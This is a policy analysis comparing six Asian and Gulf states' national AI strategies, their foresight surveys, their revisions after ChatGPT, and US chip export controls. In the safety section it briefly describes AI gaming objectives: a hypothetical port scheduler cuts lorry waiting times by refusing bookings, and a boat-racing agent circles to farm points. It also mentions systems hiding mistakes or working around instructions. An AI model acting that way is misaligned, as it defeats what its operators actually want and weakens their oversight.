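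South Korea's government counted compute among its main shortages, alongside data and talent. It expected to lack almost 10,000 AI specialists between 2018 and 2022. It also worried that small firms could not afford powerful computers, so it shared public machines widely. In 2019 it gave 200 organisations 20 teraflops each, or 4 petaflops in total, and for 2020 it planned to give 800 organisations 10 to 40 teraflops each. Twenty teraflops was about what one to three of the best AI chips of the time could deliver. That was enough for a laboratory to train a small specialised model, but training a large general model takes thousands of chips working together.

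Malaysia's planners were the least worried about compute. In the survey for MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021), organisations tended to rate their computing performance as high, and the roadmap concluded that the infrastructure was good overall. These answers reflected what organisations needed at a time when most of them were only starting to use AI. The roadmap also drew on the 2018 study for Microsoft, which had advised Malaysian organisations to invest in large cloud platforms rather than more equipment of their own. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it had an interest in that advice.

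### Whether the best systems would be for sale

Singapore's officials accepted that larger economies would keep big advantages in some areas of AI, so Singapore would choose where to build its own abilities and where to "tap on the advances made by others". This approach is sensible for a small country, but it works only while others allow access, and officials did not discuss what would happen if that access ended.

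The Qatar Computing Research Institute expected a "winner takes all" trend in business and concluded that Qatar had to be excellent to compete, since good ideas and software "can originate anywhere". It came close to raising the problem this trend creates for Qatar, which also hoped to be a well-informed buyer. In a market with one or two winners, those winners can raise prices or refuse to sell.

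The UAE government hoped that local start-ups would keep the economy from "being reliant on adapting imported ideas and products". Officials' stated reason was that local products would suit the local market better, although the quoted phrase sounds like an argument for sovereign models, AI models that a state builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. They also planned incentives to attract foreign AI companies.

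SDAIA pointed to Saudi Arabia's multi-billion investments in Tesla, Uber and the Japanese group SoftBank as a sign of the kingdom's commitment to AI. These stakes bring income and sometimes influence, but they do not allow the kingdom to overrule another government's export controls.

Korea had the most recent experience of losing a supplier. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to Korea of three materials that Korean firms needed to make chips and displays. In its AI strategy, the Korean government cited these controls and the trade conflict between the United States and China as reasons for economic uncertainty. It planned large investments in Korean AI chips but presented them as a way to win a growing market. The strategy has no discussion of whether foreign governments could restrict AI models or cloud services as Japan had restricted materials.

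### How high a middle power could rise

Korea set the most exact target. Officials put the country's AI technology at 81.6 per cent of the American level in 2018 and aimed for 90 per cent in 2022 and 95 per cent in 2030. They had some reason for confidence, because the figure had risen almost eight points from 73.9 per cent in 2016, and the target allowed twelve years to gain another thirteen. But reaching it also depended on how fast American technology advanced, and other countries were improving too. Between 2016 and 2018, China rose from 71.8 to 88.1 per cent and overtook Korea.

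The UAE's strategy was inconsistent about its aim. In his foreword, the minister for AI wanted the country to be "one of the leading nations" by 2031, while the goal in the executive summary was to become "the world leader" by the same year. Two pages later, officials explained that they did not mean leadership in every technology and sector. They also acknowledged that public investment in AI could not match private companies' spending. Only 0.19 per cent of the UAE's population worked as full-time researchers, compared with 0.66 per cent in Singapore.

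Singapore's officials aimed to lead in using AI, while some other governments chose niches. MOSTI's top civil servant wrote that Malaysia wanted to do more than use technology, and the roadmap picked supply chains as the field where the country could lead the world. Qatari researchers hoped their country would become "a critical player in the AI economy of future" if it acted before it was too late, according to their blueprint, quoted in Gulf Times. Digital Watch's *Qatar’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2019)* lists the fields they had in mind, including precision medicine, food security, Arabic and gas.

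Choosing a niche, like planning one tool for each job, assumes that each task needs its own specialised system. If that is true of freight and Arabic, a small country can become the best at building a system for one of them. But if one foreign model can do both fairly well, the specialist has to compete with a company that spreads its costs over customers everywhere. No government appears to have tested its niche against that possibility.

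### Safety as ethics and trust

Officials in all six states wrote about ethics, and in several of them the aim was to make people willing to use AI. The Smart Nation Singapore strategy put its safety measures under the heading of a "progressive and trusted environment". They included the model framework for companies, training in AI ethics, and a university centre on AI and data governance with S$4.5 million over five years. Qatar's researchers called for an ethics framework "rooted in local context" and careful debate about AI in warfare and policing (QCAI, 2019). In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA expected ethical rules to guide data protection and reassure investors.

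Rules of this kind govern the people who build and use AI, and a badly aligned system can satisfy them. For example, a port might tell an AI scheduler to shorten lorry waiting times, and the scheduler might do so by turning bookings away. It could still pass an ethics review if it treated every haulier equally, protected their data and explained each decision, even though the port wanted to move more freight.

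The Korean government's strategy included one measure that might help in such a case, an emergency stop or "kill switch". The strategy listed it among the legal questions about AI and included it in an outline of a framework law as a minimum protection for new technologies. A kill switch works if somebody notices the problem in time and the system stops on command, both of which are reasonable to expect with a factory robot. Most of the strategy's other safety work dealt with people who misuse AI, for example to make deepfakes or attack computer networks.

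Singapore's public research agency had a programme closer to alignment. Its researchers accepted that people did not fully understand how AI systems reached decisions, and hoped to build systems that could explain themselves and understand human intentions, mainly to help people and robots work together. In the UAE, officials expected early pilots to reveal unintended consequences and asked a national council to review "global risks from AI", but did not name any of those risks. None of the Korean, Singaporean or Emirati strategies discussed the possibility that an AI system might hide a mistake or work around its instructions.

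### What officials could have known in 2019

By the end of 2019 there were public warnings about all of these assumptions, the clearest of them about compute. In May 2018 the American laboratory OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, the largest runs would grow 15 to 20 times in about 14 or 15 months, while Singapore planned to expand its supercomputing capacity by that much over five years. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, partly in computing, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

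Officials could still have had good reasons to discount OpenAI's warning. The analysis covered only record-breaking experiments, and nobody could expect costs to keep growing so fast for long. A hospital does not need a record-breaking model to read eye scans, so the warning mattered only if the largest models became useful for ordinary work.

An early sign of more general AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Without specific training for these tasks, GPT-2 could answer some questions, summarise articles and translate a little, though often badly. Few experts expected general AI soon. In a survey published in 2017, 352 machine-learning researchers gave, on average, an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. A Korean or Singaporean official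 who planned for narrow tools until 2030 therefore agreed with most of the field. GPT-2 gave planners good reason to write a scenario about general models, though not yet to expect them.

Access to a leading model could depend on its developer's decision alone. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and published it only on 5 November 2019, eight days before Singapore launched its strategy. Governments were also starting to restrict the trade in AI. In October 2019 the United States put SenseTime and Yitu, two Chinese AI companies, on a list of firms to which Americans could not sell technology without a licence. Singapore's strategy, published the next month, carries endorsements from executives of both companies and names SenseTime as a partner in training doctoral students.

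It was common knowledge that the United States and China led the field. EDB's *Singapore maps out route to becoming AI powerhouse* mentioned their dominance in its account of the launch, and The National's *Singapore leverages strengths with new AI strategy* asked what chances smaller nations had. Commentators usually presented this as a problem of competition, but participants in the Singapore government's 2018 workshop on AI had already discussed depending on a few exporters.

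There was also public evidence, mostly from games, that AI systems could act against their makers' intentions. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly because that scored more points, even as its boat crashed and caught fire. South Korea's strategy did cite researchers who worried about much worse outcomes. Its table of other countries' codes of ethics includes a February 2018 report on harmful AI from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. The report was probably *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt with people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, so officials would have learned little from it about systems that misbehave on their own.

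How much each government could have known about frontier AI depended on when it wrote its strategy. The UAE finished before GPT-2 existed. Saudi Arabia published its strategy in October 2020, five months after OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model that could write, translate and produce simple code from a few examples. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 for download. Customers had to apply to use it over the internet, and in September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Malaysia wrote its roadmap after that, when there was already a working example of a general model that its owner could refuse to supply.

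## How AI progress compared with the forecasts, and how the strategies were rewritten

None of the first AI strategies gave a date for the arrival of general AI models, so their timing can't be checked. South Korea's expert surveys are easier to check. In 2016, Korean experts predicted the years in which several uses of AI would become common, and most of those years had passed by December 2026. The experts were right about AI assistants but far too early on self-driving cars.

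The strategies were meant to run until 2025, 2030 or 2031, but they did not last that long. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions, write and translate on almost any subject, and governments changed course over the next few years. Outside events explain these changes better than foresight work does.

### The tipping point in Korea's fifth survey

The organisers of Korea's fifth survey chose 24 important technologies from a list of 45 and asked when each would reach its tipping point, the moment it would begin to spread quickly through society. The science ministry published the answers in the book *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* ("The moment technology changes the world", 2017).

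The organisers took the idea of a tipping point from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who grouped the buyers of a new product by how soon they buy it. Enthusiasts make up the first 2.5 per cent and early adopters the next 13.5 per cent. Once these 16 per cent have bought the product, more cautious people start to follow. The organisers set the tipping point at 16 per cent of the market for a technology they expected to replace an older one completely. If they expected it to replace only part of the market, they used 16 per cent of that part. They thought self-driving cars would eventually make up 75 per cent of new car sales, so they set the tipping point at 12 per cent.

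This rule did not suit every technology. The tipping point for a smart electricity grid was when a city of at least a million people had one. For rollable screens it was when one company put one in a mobile product, and for drones it was when operators could keep accidents to two or fewer per million flight hours. The dates are therefore hard to compare, since one manufacturer could bring rollable screens to their tipping point but reaching 12 per cent of car sales required millions of buyers.

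The organisers ran a separate Delphi survey on these 24 technologies in late 2016, and 2,691 experts completed both rounds. The organisers published the median forecast year for Korea and for the leading country, which was the United States for all four technologies below. The first three are uses of AI, and the fourth concerns the chips that AI runs on.

| Technology | Tipping point | United States | South Korea | Result |
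|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 16 per cent of smartphone users have a personal assistant that understands people and talks with them | 2024 | 2027 | Roughly on time in the United States, early in Korea |
| Self-driving car | 12 per cent of new car sales | 2023 | 2028 | Far too early for the United States |
| Intelligent home robot | Networked robots in 8 per cent of homes | 2024 | 2028 | Depends on what counts as a robot |
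| Chips made from materials that outperform silicon | A major manufacturer makes trial products for mass production | 2024 | 2026 | Silicon still dominant |

The paper acknowledged the method's limits. It noted that few people had foreseen how widely smartphones would spread, and cited a comparison in which the important keywords in a ten-year outlook did not match those that were important in the years that followed.

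The book also takes its definition of intelligent information technology from the government's AI plan of December 2016, although Korean law envisages the survey informing the government's plans. The plan could hardly have used the survey's results, because the second Delphi round closed on 12 December, the month the plan came out. According to 梁曉昀, a researcher at National Taiwan University, the Fourth Basic Plan for science and technology, which covered 2018 to 2022, used the fifth survey.

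### AI assistants arrived on time

In 2016 the best-known AI assistants were Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which could play music or report the weather. The experts expected a better assistant to reach 16 per cent of American smartphone users in 2024. By early that year nearly a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Trying it once is not the same as using it as a personal assistant, so that kind of use may have reached 16 per cent a little later, but the forecast was close.

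The experts were too cautious about Korea, predicting 2027, three years after the United States. By spring 2025 about 10 million people in Korea, roughly a fifth of the country's smartphone users, were using ChatGPT's app each month. ChatGPT ran in American data centres, and Koreans could use it as soon as it came out. A three-year delay would have been plausible if Korean firms had needed to build their own assistant first.

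According to the paper, Korean developers in this field relied almost entirely on foreign open-source software for the basic technology. The paper called for the government to provide computing facilities that many researchers could share. When asked what the government should do first, 41.2 per cent of the experts chose training people and 30.9 per cent chose developing the technology.

The definition was easier to meet because it did not specify how well an assistant had to understand people. The same chapter describes Siri as the first commercial service of this kind, so anyone who counted Siri could argue that the United States had passed the tipping point before the experts answered.

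The forecast for the years after 2024 was less accurate. It was that AI would spread first as a personal assistant, then help doctors and lawyers make decisions, later take part in important political and economic decisions, and finally perform most human mental functions. Several of these stages were expected to need new kinds of algorithm. In practice, one general model could plan a holiday, draft a contract and write a computer program. A government that relied on this sequence would have expected more time between the stages than it got.

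### Self-driving cars did not

The experts expected 12 per cent of new cars sold in America in 2023, or about 1.8 million, to steer, accelerate and brake without help from the driver. The actual number was close to zero. That year Mercedes won approval in Nevada and California for a system that could take over the driving, but only in slow traffic on certain motorways.

The same book cites a forecast that should have raised doubts. It predicted that carmakers would sell 8,000 self-driving cars in North America, western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in 2020 and 95.4 million in 2035, or growth of 87 per cent a year. At that steady rate, sales in all three regions would have been only about 52,000 in 2023. To reach 1.8 million in the United States alone, they would have had to grow more than 200-fold in three years. The organisers used this forecast to set the 12 per cent threshold but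 apparently did not compare it with the experts' answers.

They also got the order wrong. They expected private self-driving cars to become common first, followed by driverless taxis in a few areas, then fully automatic driving on motorways and later on busy city streets. Instead the taxis came first. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix by 2020, when no private buyer could get such a car. A taxi company can keep its cars on streets it has mapped in detail and spread the cost of expensive sensors over thousands of trips, which a family cannot do.

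Whether the forecast for home robots came true depends on how its wording is read. If an internet-connected robot vacuum cleaner counts, the share of American homes with a robot had probably passed 8 per cent by 2024, but no country had come close if the experts meant a machine that can do several different chores.

In 2017 manufacturers were developing 7-nanometre silicon chips. The forecast was that 5 nanometres might be possible, with great difficulty and at great cost, and that within several years manufacturers would no longer be able to improve chips by shrinking them. But Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC began making 3-nanometre silicon chips in 2022, and TSMC moved on to 2 nanometres in 2025. These names no longer correspond to the size of any real part of a chip, but each generation was still better than the last. Developers trained the AI models of the 2020s on silicon chips, so a planner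 who expected progress in chips to stall would also have underestimated AI.

### What officials expected in 2020 and 2022

In August 2020 the Korean government announced a strategy for 2045, the hundredth anniversary of the country's liberation from Japan. According to Hwang's *From '2045 Science and Technology' to Regenerative Teeth and Space Development*, it set out eight challenges and more than 160 example technologies, and the science ministry planned to use it to guide the five-year Basic Plans. The ministry published the full text that October with STEPI and the technology university KAIST, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency translated it into Japanese as *イノベート・コリア 2045*.

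The Korean paper mentions a forecast that AI will overtake the combined intelligence of humanity by 2045. It says that whether or when this will happen is hard to judge, but that AI will certainly have a great effect on life and industry within 20 to 30 years. That is a reasonable way to treat a forecast with so little evidence behind it. However, the paper describes a single desired future for Korea and works back from it, so it has no separate scenario for what the country should do if the forecast came true early.

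They also wrote that AI still needed large amounts of data, could not easily apply what it had learned in one field to another, and could hardly ever understand the context of a request. This was a fair description of most systems in use at the time, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 a few months earlier. By 2026 people were relying on general models every day to apply learning across fields and understand the context of requests.

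The strategy was much more cautious about self-driving cars than the experts surveyed in 2016. It suggested developing a fully self-driving car by 2045 as an example of a national goal. Four years earlier, the survey had forecast that self-driving cars would make up 12 per cent of Korean car sales by 2028. The two dates are not directly comparable, because a fully self-driving car must cope with every road and condition, but a ministry planning roads or driving jobs would have reached very different conclusions from the two documents.

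The strategy predicted that, once AI had advanced, people would define problems and think of new ideas while machines collected data and did complicated calculations. Its list of major questions for basic science included the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which an American foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. It gave no date for solving them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that, six years later, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*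 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By that account, the model did more than the calculation that the strategy had assigned to machines.

In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Korea published its sixth survey, which looks ahead to 2045. Ahn (2022), in *Analysis on Results and Changes in Recent Forecasting of Earthquake and Space*, reports that the organisers listed 241 technologies, 41 of them under digital transformation, and identified 15 with especially large expected effects. For these 15, they distinguished the tipping point from technical realisation, which means a finished laboratory version or a first prototype. The experts expected the United States to reach the tipping point first in all 15.

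The separation is useful because a working prototype may take years to become a common product, as self-driving cars have shown. But it also makes some forecasts harder to check. For example, the experts expected robots that could mine ice and metals for a base on the Moon or Mars to be technically possible by 2026 abroad and by 2034 in Korea. No robot was mining the Moon in 2026, but a machine in a laboratory could satisfy the forecast.

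Some of the AI-related forecasts are not yet due. The experts expected that robots built into homes and other buildings, able to do housework and help in a disaster, would be technically possible abroad in 2028 or 2029 and in Korea in 2032 or 2033. They also expected the United States to begin using city-wide systems that combine and act on disaster information in 2029, three or four years before Korea. For software that predicts disasters, the organisers set the tipping point at an average accuracy of 70 per cent. Ahn objects that accuracy is unsuitable because the tipping point is meant to measure how products spread through a market. The objection is sound, since a system could predict landslides well and still have no users.

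Ahn also found that forecasters often push their predicted dates later. In Japan's 2019 survey, experts gave many technologies dates 4 to 10 years later than in the 2015 survey. For example, they moved solar power stations in space from 2030 to 2040. Adding a few years to every forecast because of such cases would have worked well for self-driving cars but badly for AI assistants in Korea.

### Fourteen months against five years

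FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, gives one measure of how fast AI improved after these exercises. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

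The rise from July 2025 to September 2026 took 14 months, whereas Korea holds its national survey every five years and needs more than a year to complete one. If an expert had filled in a questionnaire in the summer of 2025, when the best systems failed almost all of these problems, a model might have solved nearly all of them before the organisers could publish the results.

However, a test score does not predict what people will use. FrontierMath consists of problems with checkable answers, and a model can improve on it without anyone building a factory or changing a law. Safety rules, the cost of sensors and rare situations on the road held back self-driving cars. A government therefore has to forecast AI's capability and its use separately, and the tipping point covers only use.

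Researchers at SPRi, a Korean state institute for software policy, question whether the tipping point works even for that. In *미래 디지털 기술 탐지*, slides for an industry conference, they argue that new technologies used to spread gradually, in the bell-shaped pattern Rogers described, but now appear suddenly and peak at once, like a shark's fin. If so, officials who wait for early adopters to show them what is coming will get little warning. ChatGPT, which gained tens of millions of users within about two months, fits this pattern better than self-driving cars do, so the argument seems stronger for software people can open on a phone than for machines they have to buy.

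### Singapore: from projects to systems

Singapore replaced its first strategy in December 2023, four years after publishing it and seven years before its 2030 target date. In the new strategy, officials described three changes of approach. They now considered AI a necessity rather than an opportunity. They wanted to work with, and compete against, the best in the world, instead of looking mainly at Singapore's own needs. They would also move from individual projects to whole systems of people, companies, data and computing.

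This last change is the closest officials came to criticising the 2019 plan, which was built around five national projects. Skilled people and computing power can serve schools, banks and shipyards, while an AI system that marks English essays is of little help to a bank or a shipyard. The government now aimed to roughly triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, and in 2024 it promised more than S$1 billion for AI over five years, twice the figure in its first strategy.

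Officials cited the rapid progress of generative AI as a reason for the new strategy. The Centre for Strategic Futures had discussed general AI and dependence on foreign suppliers with outside experts in 2018, so some civil servants were probably better prepared for ChatGPT. But no document appears to link the decision to rewrite the strategy, or any of its targets, to the Centre's work.

Singapore updated its plans again in 2026, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council, which he would chair, and national missions in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. The government had returned to choosing sectors, but kept only healthcare and, in part, transport from its 2019 list. Industries that earn money abroad replaced border clearance, schools and municipal services. Wong's role as chair also suggests that the government no longer saw AI as mainly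 a matter for the office that handled digital services.

### South Korea: a place behind the two leaders

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Korea's science ministry published a plan to make the country competitive in very large AI models. In September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol launched a National AI Committee and said Korea should be one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. His successor, Lee Jae-myung of the rival party, kept the top-three goal after taking office in June 2025.

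The new goal of a place in the world's top three differs from the main technical target of the 2019 strategy, which was to reach 95 per cent of the American level by 2030. With the United States and China in the lead, it means being the strongest of the rest, which is more realistic for a middle power. But it is less useful to planners, because a country can be third and still be far behind the first two. If American companies doubled their lead, Korea would fall short of a 95 per cent target but could still come third, and the new goal would give its ministers no reason to reconsider their plans.

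Politics also changed how much Korea spent. After the previous government cut research spending sharply, the government research budget rose 19.9 per cent to a record 35.5 trillion won ($23.9 billion) in 2026, according to The Korea Times (2026). The ministry's priorities for 2027 include the top-three goal, biotechnology, space, aviation and the marine sector.

Neither the cuts nor the increase followed a new national survey. In 2026 the government also finished the Sixth Basic Plan for science and technology, which covers 2026 to 2030. Quantum Computing Report puts the plan's public research funding at more than 200 trillion won (about $129 billion) over five years and lists its main aims as AI-driven growth and technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign technology. The last complete national survey available when the plan was written dated from before ChatGPT, so it cannot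 explain the plan's emphasis on AI.

### Malaysia and the UAE

Malaysia's first roadmap ran out in 2025, so it would have needed a new plan even without ChatGPT. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the National AI Office in December 2024 with an initial RM10 million. The office's first-year tasks included an action plan for 2026 to 2030, a code of ethics and proposals for regulation. In July 2025 the government set the goal of making Malaysia an "AI nation" by 2030.

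By creating the office, the government accepted the 2021 roadmap's criticism that ministries were planning AI separately, but it took more than three years to act on it. The old goal was to lead the world in AI for supply chains. The new one is much broader and harder to measure, since almost any country could call itself an AI nation. MIGHT's scenarios, including one where a few foreign owners control the technology, could help to test the action plan, but no published document appears to show that the office has used them this way.

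The UAE changed course without replacing its strategy. Its plan for 2031 had eight objectives, and none was to build a large general model. Yet in 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon, a family of large language models that anyone could download. The government had also opened a university devoted to AI by then.

This shift began before ChatGPT. The university dates from 2019, and the Technology Innovation Institute announced a large Arabic language model in April 2022, so ChatGPT probably encouraged leaders to move faster in a direction they had already chosen. In January 2024 Abu Dhabi set up a council for AI and advanced technology, and the emirate then invested heavily in data centres and foreign AI companies. It also still wanted to use AI, and in January 2025 it announced plans for its government to become the first to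 run fully on AI, by 2027.

The UAE government kept its old strategy, so it never had to explain what was wrong with it. Singapore's officials published a list of what they had changed, which lets readers compare the old and new plans. The UAE made its changes through new institutions and investments. This may be a quicker way to adapt, but it leaves little record of which assumptions the leaders abandoned or whether the country's many foresight teams were involved.

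### What the newest Korean exercises expect

Korea has published the most recent foresight work on technology, including a study by its state electronics institute (ETRI, 2024) that used the sixth survey's idea of the tipping point to choose eight technologies for large research projects. The team drew its candidates from 223 strategic technologies listed by the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Australia, and from about 1,800 suggestions by 16 institutions. One of the eight was the ability of artificial general intelligence to act as well as answer questions. The surveys therefore still influenced how a state institute chose its research, although the candidates came from other sources.

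SPRi's *디지털 미래기술 전망 2026* (2025) reports a Delphi exercise that reduced 100 candidate technologies to 30. Futures researchers answered a preliminary questionnaire, and technology specialists answered the main one. The institute sorted the results by how visible each development already was. It classed AI chips and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as established trends. General-purpose robots and communication between AI systems were emerging, and "distributed AI alignment" was among the weak signals, or earliest signs of change.

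It was right to class AI agents as an established trend, since companies were using them widely by 2026. But the institute took its candidates from reports by bodies such as the EU, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Gartner. Experts who choose from such a list can rank its entries well, but are unlikely to find something that everyone else has missed.

KISTEP's seventh national survey looks ahead to 2050. Asia Economy's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously* describes the programme of a forum on 21 May 2026, which KISTEP held with KAIST to present the survey's first-year results. They consisted of five large trends:

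- social change and more varied values
- the spread of AI and digital technology
- a shrinking and ageing population
- the climate crisis
- uncertainty in the global order.

AI had become much more prominent by 2026, when it was part of one of the five main headings. In the fifth survey, "AI and automation" had been one of 40 trends. The headings give no dates for particular AI capabilities, so nobody will be able to check them as the 2010 panels checked the early surveys. Speakers at the forum were also due to discuss how technology might widen social divisions and reduce trust, which suggests that KISTEP wanted to look beyond the technology itself.

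The science ministry also began a new long-term strategy in 2026, setting up a 2045 Science and Technology Frontier Strategy Committee led jointly by the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and the president of KAIST. Digital Today reports that one of its eight subcommittees covers "superintelligence and hyperconnectivity". Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. The previous 2045 strategy, from 2020, mentioned this possibility but declined to judge it, whereas the ministry has now assigned a group of experts to plan for it.

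The ministry has also changed its goals for science. The 2020 strategy deliberately put safety, health and trust ahead of growth rates and world rankings, on the grounds that technology was changing too quickly for the government to choose which technologies to back. The new committee aims to make Korea one of the top three science and technology powers by 2045. It will identify the technologies the country is likely to need, publish an interim draft by the end of 2026 and finish the strategy in April 2027. If AI keeps improving at the pace of 2025 and 2026, the subcommittee on superintelligence may have to revise its part before then.

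## Compute: what each state has built, bought and been allowed to import

Of the six countries' first AI strategies, only South Korea's listed compute among the country's main shortages, along with data and skilled people. By December 2026 all six governments wanted a larger supply of advanced chips and more electricity to run them, and how many chips each could get depended partly on US export licensing.

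### Why chips became a political good

Developers need advanced chips both to train AI models and to run them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. A government cannot quickly build a rival to this supply chain, however much money it has.

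The United States controls the trade in advanced chips through export licences. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can need American permission. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that only large clusters of advanced chips can train the most capable models, so a government that decides where the clusters go can influence who builds such models. A finished model is harder to contain, because a thief can copy the file and send it anywhere at once.

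According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, American officials want the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the best AI systems. They also want the rest of the world to buy American technology rather than Chinese. These aims conflict, and American policy has changed several times since 2023 as officials' priorities shifted between them.

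### The ranking of January 2025

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration AI chips worldwide. South Korea was one of 18 favoured partners, along with Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe. Companies from these places could buy the best chips without a licence if they promised, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes stayed under strict controls. Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in a middle group of about 150 countries.

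The Bureau would give each country in the middle group an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This measure is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so a country could import about 50,000 of them. A government could double this by making security commitments to the United States, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

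The Bureau measured the allocation by performance rather than number of chips, so better chips would use it up faster. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scores about 40,000, which would have cut the allocation to about 20,000 chips. According to the market research firm TrendForce, buyers could get more through small orders of up to 1,699 H100s, which needed only prior notice, and companies that met strict security conditions could apply for larger amounts. American cloud companies with approved status could put no more than 7 per cent of their capacity in any one middle-group country.

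The Bureau's officials said openly that the standard allocation was meant to let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The allocation was the same for Singapore, with six million people, as for India, with more than 1.4 billion, so it reflected American trust rather than need.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the plan could backfire by pushing countries that could not buy enough American chips towards Chinese technology. Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026, and Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had based their AI plans on more compute. A shift to Chinese technology was a reasonable fear over a decade, but less so over two or three years, because Chinese firms could not make enough advanced chips even for customers at home.

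The Trump administration dropped the plan on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's AI chip export controls could go either way for Korea* (2025), the Commerce Department complained that the plan would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". *US Lifts Malaysia AI Chip Export Restrictions* (Chee, 2025) described the decision as the end of the limits on Malaysia. The Gulf states gained less because they had needed licences since 2023 under older controls that remained in place.

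### The rules since November 2026

The United States published new controls on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the diffusion rule, which the bureau had never enforced. It also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China.

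| Importing state | Chips for a local company | Chips for an American company's data centre there |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Licence | No licence, if the exporter files reports |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Licence | Licence |

For Malaysia and Singapore, the exception for American companies matters as much as the new requirement. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without permission, while a Malaysian company there has to apply and may be refused. It is now harder for a government to help its own firms control more compute than to host American firms.

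Under earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them in a third country and train its model over the internet. To close this gap, the Bureau now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed state. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips. That many chips would take up around 1 per cent of a 100-megawatt data centre.

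Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. The threshold also applies if an operator takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Officials warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, which gives their governments a reason to enforce the US rules in private data centres.

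American policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China itself case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The November controls came as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links their timing to both. American rules for Malaysia went from a planned quota to no limit to a licence requirement in less than two years, while a data centre takes two or three years to plan and build.

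### South Korea: memory, orders and a budget

South Korea is the only one of these states that makes a component chip designers cannot do without. SK hynix and Samsung produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to an AI processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Nvidia could not ship its best products without these two suppliers.

This gives Korea limited bargaining power. The government does not own either company, and both need Nvidia's orders as much as Nvidia needs their memory. The United States has also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, including memory that Korean firms make with American technology, so Seoul cannot freely decide who receives it.

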